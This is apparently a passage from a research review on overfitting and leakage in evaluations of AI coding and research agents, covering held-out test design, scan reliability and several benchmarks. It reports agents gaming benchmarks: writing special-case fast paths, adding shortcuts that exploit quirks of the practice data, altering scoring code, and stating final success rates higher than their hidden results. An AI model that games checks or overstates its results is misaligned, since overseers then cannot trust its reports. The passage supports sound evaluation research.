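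Using recent tasks is a more direct remedy. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five tasks from conference papers published in 2025, probably after the training cutoffs of widely used models. It kept the datasets, scoring code and existing methods but removed each paper's own method, and human reviewers checked that no hint of that method remained. This protection expires when newer models train on those papers.

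AppSci-Bench separately checks that the agent does not recognize the source of a task. This is necessary because two of the seven tasks reuse evaluation data from an existing benchmark, and 30 of the 50 customer-records questions come from another. The check provides only partial protection, because a model may remember an answer without being able to identify its source.

### How reliable automated scans are

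Researchers can scan an agent's logs and code for all of these problems, but the scans produce many false alarms. Chan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check medal-winning runs for rule violations. It flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning runs by o1-preview with AIDE for writing predictions by hand, and human reviewers rejected every alarm.

Srivastava and colleagues had a similar experience with AppSci-Bench. Before any scored run, a program searched the agent's files, its exchanges with the language model and the event log for words that might indicate a leak. The developers deliberately made the search oversensitive. It raised 348 alarms across the seven tasks, but people who read the flagged passages found no real leaks. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented. The result doesn't show how many leaks the search would miss, since a leak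 need not contain any of the chosen words.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well a language model could detect data leakage in the work of AI scientist systems, which run research projects and write up the results. When the model could read only the finished paper, its verdict was correct in 45.5% of cases, worse than a coin flip. When it could also read the logs and code, it was correct in 80.0% of cases, finding 83% of the leaks but wrongly flagging 22% of the clean projects.

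Few audits seem to have counted how often agent-written machine-learning code leaks held-out data, so it is hard to say how useful such a detector would be. If 5% of 1,000 projects had a leak, the detector would find about 42 of the 50 leaks and raise 209 false alarms, so people would have to read about 250 projects to find the 42.

Planting known violations is one way to measure what a scan misses. ResearchGym has an inspection agent that reads the logs, version history and changed files after each run, looking for altered scoring code, leaked data and suspiciously perfect results. Garikaparthi and colleagues planted known violations during development and revised the agent's instructions until it detected them better. Its success on those cases is therefore a visible score, and a fair estimate of what it misses would require planted violations that weren't used to revise the instructions.

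## Designing held-out tests and reading their results

Even secret held-out data can miss a failure if they contain the wrong instances, so the choice of instances depends on which failure the test has to detect.

### What each kind of test can reveal

Testing a solution on fresh instances from the original distribution shows whether it memorized answers or its score was inflated by selection. Instances with new sizes, parameters or data statistics are used to test for specialization. Both tests are needed to identify specialization, because a solution that does badly on new sizes may also do badly on new instances of the old sizes.

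A claim that a method is general needs testing in several settings. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in which an agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimizer or a training objective. The agent cannot change the scoring code, and a size limit applies where it can alter the model. Every task tests the same method in at least three settings, for example on different datasets or with larger models.

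On each metric, the worst existing human-designed method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, so a severe failure in one setting lowers it sharply. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a task score of 0.43, which is lower than that of a method that scores 0.5 everywhere. One large gain can still make up for two moderate losses, since scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.52.

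Testing at full scale is often too expensive. Lyu and colleagues use a smaller version of a setting only if it still ranks the existing methods in the published order. This check filters out some misleading small settings, but it can't prove that a gain would hold at full scale. With three existing methods, a random ranking would pass one time in six, and a new method may respond to scale differently from the existing ones.

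Two experiments by Lyu and colleagues seem to conflict on whether repeated testing leads to overfitting. In the main experiment, agents had at most three test runs per task. For most models, the gap between results on one setting that differed from the rest and results on the others shrank from the first proposal to the final one. In the other experiment, much longer searches received scores from only two of three settings. An evolutionary search and a method that keeps training the language model on its own results both maintained or raised their scores on those two settings, but their scores on the hidden setting fell.

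Three test runs give little opportunity for overfitting, which could explain the contrast. But Lyu and colleagues mention hiding a setting only for the longer searches, so the agents in the main experiment may also have received scores on the unusual setting. The researchers also tried the training method on only two tasks.

### Patterns of results and their causes

The next table lists common patterns, where "gain" means the improvement over the starting solution or a baseline.

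| Pattern | Likely cause | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The score collapses in a clean rerun on the same instances | The candidate defeated the scorer, or the scoring code has a bug | Repair the scorer and rescore all candidates |
| The score survives a clean rerun, but the gain shrinks on fresh instances of the same kind | Selection inflation or memorization | Use more instances, and try to reproduce the gain from a short description |
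| The gain holds on fresh instances of the same kind but shrinks or reverses on new sizes, parameters or statistics | Specialization | Change one property at a time |
| The output is correct on measured configurations and wrong on others | A bug in code that the search never ran, or an assumption that holds only for the measured cases | Test the correctness of every branch |
| The gain vanishes on one configuration, where the old and new solutions are both near the limit | No room for improvement | Compare both with the hardware limit or a known optimum |
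| Reference solutions lose as much on the held-out instances as the candidate does | A harder held-out set | Compare the size of the two gaps |
| The gain holds on the planned test but disappears on newly collected data of the same kind | Leakage, or an unnoticed shift in the new data | Look for duplicates and disclosed settings, and rescore a reference solution |
| Identical runs give different results | Noise in the measurement or the search | Repeat both |
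| The gain holds on every test, but the solution is useless in practice | The metric differs from the goal | Measure what the metric leaves out, such as training time |

When a held-out test changes several properties at once, it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. In Gallego's sumcheck task, the held-out configuration changed both the number of functions and the prime. Opus and Gemini both failed, Opus because of its fast path for two functions and Gemini because it had tuned the code for the measured prime. Their held-out speedups were nearly the same, at 0.90 and 0.93. Two more configurations, each changing only one property, would have distinguished the two causes without anyone reading the code.

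### Who sees what, and how often

Hidden Consistent Evaluation uses separate data for search feedback and for choosing the final submission. To estimate how good that submission is, researchers also need a test set that has not influenced any decision, and they should score only the frozen submission on it.

*OWE-Bench* enforces this separation by scoring submissions on a separate machine without network access. Only the files named in the task instructions leave the agent's workspace, and packages that the agent installed during development don't carry over.

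The final set stops being held-out data once its results lead someone to change the solution and test again. Under the bounds for reused validation data, a single test on 5,000 examples has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Testing ten candidates fixed in advance raises the margin to only 2.4 points. If the ten are instead chosen one at a time based on earlier results, the margin is 3.3 points when the test reports only pass or fail, and 9.0 points when it reports exact accuracies.

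Selecting an attempt by its score on a small hidden set can mislead, even if the set is used only once. One *OWE-Bench* task asks for a program that designs inexpensive concrete buildings, and its hidden set contains ten buildings. For each model, the researchers selected the best of eight attempts, once by score on the provided buildings and once by score on the hidden ones. On 16 new buildings, the attempts selected by their score on the provided buildings earned 0.030 more reward than those selected by their hidden score.

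The same problem affects claims that an agent discarded its best work. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games, then scored about 5,000 saved intermediate versions on games the agents had not seen. In a dungeon game with 80 test games, the best version from a session seemed to beat the submitted one by a median of 0.05 on a score that rewards winning quickly. When Huang and Xiao chose the best version on half of the games and measured its advantage on the other half, the median advantage fell to 0.01.

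This technique, called cross-fitting, also works for the oracle gaps on MLE-bench. Choosing a candidate on half of the test examples and scoring it on the other half would remove the part of the gap due to luck on the test set.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of the time, and researchers want to detect a gap of two percentage points between its validation and held-out accuracy. With $n$ examples in each set, the gap equals two standard errors when

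$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}} = 0.02,$$

which gives $n = 1{,}800$. This is a minimum. With 1,800 examples in each set, a true gap of two points passes the threshold only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to be too small as too large. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,600 examples in each set.

A large held-out set cannot fully compensate for a small validation set. With 900 validation examples, the validation score alone has a standard error of one point, so a two-point gap between the validation and held-out scores is at most two standard errors, even if the held-out set is unlimited in size. Such a gap would still show that the validation score was too high, but it could not show that the search caused this, since an unlucky draw of 900 examples can also inflate the score of a model fixed in advance.

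Comparing two models on the same examples takes less data than comparing them on separate examples, because many of their errors coincide. If two models differ by two points and exactly one of them is right on 6% of the examples, about 600 examples are enough for the difference to equal two standard errors. This is a reason to score the starting solution on the held-out set as well.

For GPU programs and packing rules, the number of held-out configurations matters more than the number of measurements of each one. Timing one held-out size a thousand times gives a precise result for that size but no information about how much results vary between sizes.

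### Gallego's six rules

From the audit of GPU programs, Gallego derives six rules for held-out tests:

1. **Check task descriptions for held-out settings.** A disclosed setting becomes one more target for the search.
2. **Assume that a model can guess any setting from a short public list.** A model can prepare for standard hash widths or well-known moduli even if nobody mentions them.
3. **Don't rely on instructions.** In the sumcheck task, Opus kept to the letter of the rules and still wrote a fast path.
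4. **Know what a code scan misses.** A text search for branches that test parameter values is cheap and finds explicit special cases before any held-out run. It cannot find a wrong constant or a slowdown that involves no branch.
5. **Measure held-out performance as well as correctness.** Eight of the nine programs tuned for measured cases were correct on the held-out configuration but slower than the program the search had started from.
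6. **Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.** A rate alone mixes specialized programs with programs that had no room to improve, and it counts programs written for a disclosed setting as successes.

Held-out settings mainly need to be undisclosed and impossible to list in advance. The most informative tests in the study changed the distribution of the input data, ran a subroutine in a more demanding context or used arithmetic that the search had never run. Gallego recommends unusual problem sizes because the models had prepared mainly for powers of two.

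Drawing the held-out size at random after the search makes guessing its exact value nearly useless. A program can still do poorly on part of the size range, so the test should draw several sizes from across the full range.

If the task description never says that a program must handle skewed data, failure on skewed data may only mean that the programmer guessed wrong about the requirements. To keep the test fair, the description can state the range of conditions a solution must cover without revealing the test values.

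The evidence for the third rule is weaker than the rule's wording suggests. Every model received the instructions, so the study shows that the instructions did not prevent specialization, but not whether they reduced it.

### Why a raw gap is not proof of overfitting

*OWE-Bench* contains 26 engineering tasks, 21 of which allow a comparison between the cases given to the agent and the hidden ones. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task. The final solutions scored on average 18 points lower on the hidden cases, with the same scoring formula used for both sets. A score of 100 is an estimate of what current technology can achieve. The next table groups the tasks by how the provided cases relate to the hidden ones.

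| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same distribution as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 and 54.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 and 34.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 and 69.9 |

The two largest gaps were on tasks that deliberately test distribution shift. In one, the agent must develop a method for detecting faults in machines it has no data on. In the other, it must develop a method for filling in the cloud-covered parts of satellite images of new regions. A low score on these tasks may only mean that the problem is hard. On five of the nine tasks with matching distributions, the gap was at most 3.1 points.

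Some gaps come from all-or-nothing scoring, where one undetected bug can produce a large gap even if the program's measured speed is real. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

A different mix of cases can also produce a gap between provided and hidden scores. Suppose a design program scores 60 on low buildings and 40 on tall ones, whether or not the agent has seen them. If 80% of the provided buildings and 40% of the hidden ones are low, the program scores 56 on the provided set and 48 on the hidden set, an eight-point gap without any overfitting.

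A reference solution can correct for differences in difficulty. If $D$ is the score on the provided cases and $H$ the score on the hidden ones, the excess gap is

$$(D_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{agent}}) - (D_{\text{ref}} - H_{\text{ref}}).$$

The excess of 0.107 (about 11 points) that *OWE-Bench* found for the concrete buildings is a figure of this kind. Half of it followed building size and may reflect the mix of buildings, because the agents' designs apparently lost more on certain sizes than the reference designs did. The other half is only about five points, and its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for the total is wide (0.019 to 0.187).

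A raw gap can also understate overfitting. The gap on the concrete task averaged 3.1 points across all 14 models, but only six models were compared with the reference designs. If those six had a similar raw gap, the reference designs must have scored about eight points higher on the hidden buildings than on the provided ones. The raw gap would then leave out most of the agents' disadvantage.

Most tasks have no such reference, but comparing models on the same cases is a partial substitute. Thirteen of the 14 models had average gaps of 10 to 22 points, while Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 35. On two machine-part reconstruction tasks, it ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain this, because all models faced the same hidden cases. In a database task, Argon had added shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data.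 However, the comparison cannot detect overfitting that all the models share.

Even with these gaps, the visible scores were useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt out of eight that scored highest on the provided cases raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain an oracle could achieve. The benefit was smallest on the tasks with the largest gaps.

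### Contest programs on private tests

Programming contests often have a public set of test cases and a private set that decides the final ranking. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 searches by four open-source systems that evolve programs. On ten problems from the AtCoder heuristic contests, which ask for good solutions to hard optimization problems, they took each program that had set a new best score on the public tests during a search and scored it again on the private tests.

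The evaluation covered 30 combinations of a search and a problem. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems tested. On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. Both systems worked with the same test cases, so the contest's choice of cases alone cannot explain ShinkaEvolve's loss.

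The sample is too small to rank the systems. Thirty combinations across four systems give seven or eight each, so 30% is two or three problems. A second search with the same system might have ended differently on ahc024. The most common type of edit in the recorded searches was changing numerical constants. Such edits could fit a program to the public cases, but Pelleriti and colleagues did not test whether they caused the losses.

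### Evolving one program for related tasks

A search can also use more varied evidence from the start. RAISE did this by adding difficult item lists. Gozeten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Multi-Task Optimization for LLM-Guided Program Discovery*, evolve one program for several related tasks before adapting it to each. In one example, the program has to pack $n$ circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible:

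1. A shared search scores every program by its average result for 20, 22, 24 and 26 circles.
2. For each of these numbers, a separate search starts from a program found in the first step and improves it for that number alone.

If the shared search has $S$ iterations and each of the $K$ separate searches has $A$, the fair comparison is with $K$ ordinary searches of $B$ iterations each, where $S + KA = KB$. For example, a shared search of 60 iterations and four separate searches of 15 use 120 iterations in total, the same as four ordinary searches of 30.

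The best program to start a search from depends on whether the goal is to do well on the target task or on new sizes. Across eight families of tasks and five language models, starting from the shared program that was already best on the target task beat ordinary search in 35 of 40 comparisons. On new sizes, such as 21, 23 and 25 circles, starting from the program with the best average usually worked better. The separate searches still specialized somewhat, since programs adapted to 20 circles did best on 21 and those adapted to 26 did best on 25.

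The clearest gap between validation and test results was in forecasts of daily COVID-19 deaths across 266 time series. Evolving a separate preprocessing program for each series, with five iterations per program, reduced a standard measure of forecasting error by 12.3% on the validation data but increased it by 1.1% on the test data. Evolving a single program on all the series for 1,330 iterations reduced the test error by 13.2%.

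Each approach used 1,330 iterations in total, but the shared program benefited from all of them, while each separate program had only five. The shared program's better test result may therefore come partly from a longer search. The gap for the separate programs still shows that even five iterations on a single noisy series can select changes that don't carry over.

Gozeten and colleagues also tried the method on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a program has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. They selected 20 puzzles that ordinary search with Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to solve. In 19 of them, the program fit every example but gave the wrong answer for the hidden grid. Evolving programs on rotated, mirrored and recolored versions of the same puzzles, which require no new data, solved up to 13 of the 20. But because all 20 were chosen from puzzles the first search had failed to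 solve, a second ordinary search would probably have solved some of them too.

### Refreshing the validation cases

Telling an agent to check its work more carefully may not help if it keeps using the same cases. In an *OWE-Bench* experiment, agents received 192 finished solutions and had another hour to improve each one. Half of the runs included an instruction to compare every change with the current solution on the provided cases and to keep the original if nothing was better. Agents resubmitted the original in 18% of runs with this instruction and 3% without it, but the average hidden scores were nearly equal. In 80 of the 92 runs that lowered the hidden score, the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen.

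The agents in Huang and Xiao's dungeon game had a similar problem. They chose their own test games, and in 65 of the 91 sessions they ended themselves, the last check included only games they had already used. In 18 of the 21 cases where an agent stated a final success rate, that rate was higher than the result on the hidden games.

Huang and Xiao then tested whether new games would help:

1. They paused a session partway through and made two copies of it.
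2. Both copies continued from the same message, with the same limits.
3. One copy kept validating on the old set of games, while the other received a new set from the same distribution. The agent was not told which it had.
4. Both final programs played the same 80 hidden games.

With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new games did better in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 20.1), or about ten more wins out of 80. The same copy doing better in all nine pairs would be unlikely by chance (about 0.4% in a two-sided test). However, three more pairs were started but not completed, and if all three had gone the other way, the result would no longer be statistically significant.

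Two other models showed no clear benefit. Claude Opus 5 completed all 12 pairs, but its programs were typically already winning all 80 hidden games when the sessions split, which left almost no room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had plenty of room to improve, but the 95% interval for its eight pairs ran from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 2.5. Three of its eight sessions in each group never used the validation games.

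The positive result comes from one model and one game. The benefit may not have come entirely from avoiding overfitting, because the copy with new games had seen more games in total. Giving the other copy the same number of games from the start would separate the effect of new games from that of more data.

### What better tests cost

Held-out examples cannot be used for training. If a task has 10,000 labeled examples and the design reserves 10% for search feedback and 10% for the final choice, 8,000 remain. Each reserved set has 1,000 examples, so an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, which is too large to detect a two-point gap reliably. AIRA2 reserved the same share of its training data and still did much better than without the protocol. Retraining the chosen method on all the data can recover some of the lost performance, but the held-out score was then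 measured on a different model from the one in use.

Refreshing the test cases makes scores harder to compare. If a game-playing program wins half of its 80 games, its win rate has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. If two such programs play different sets of 80 games, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 7.9 points. Having both play the same new set cancels some of this noise, but the current best program then has to play again every time the set changes.

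Broader tests also use more computing time. Running all 140 of Lyu and colleagues' tasks once takes about 705 hours on an H100 GPU, so they also offer a 30-task set that takes 99 hours.

Selecting for breadth can lower performance on the cases that matter most to a user. In a family of sorting tasks, ordinary search with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.528, while the three versions of shared search scored between 0.457 and 0.484.

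The value of good performance beyond the measured cases depends on how often other cases occur. For example, GPT-5.5's Fourier transform ran 2.95 times as fast as the original program on the measured sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out one. This specialized program saves time overall only if sizes like the held-out one take up less than about 16% of the original program's running time.
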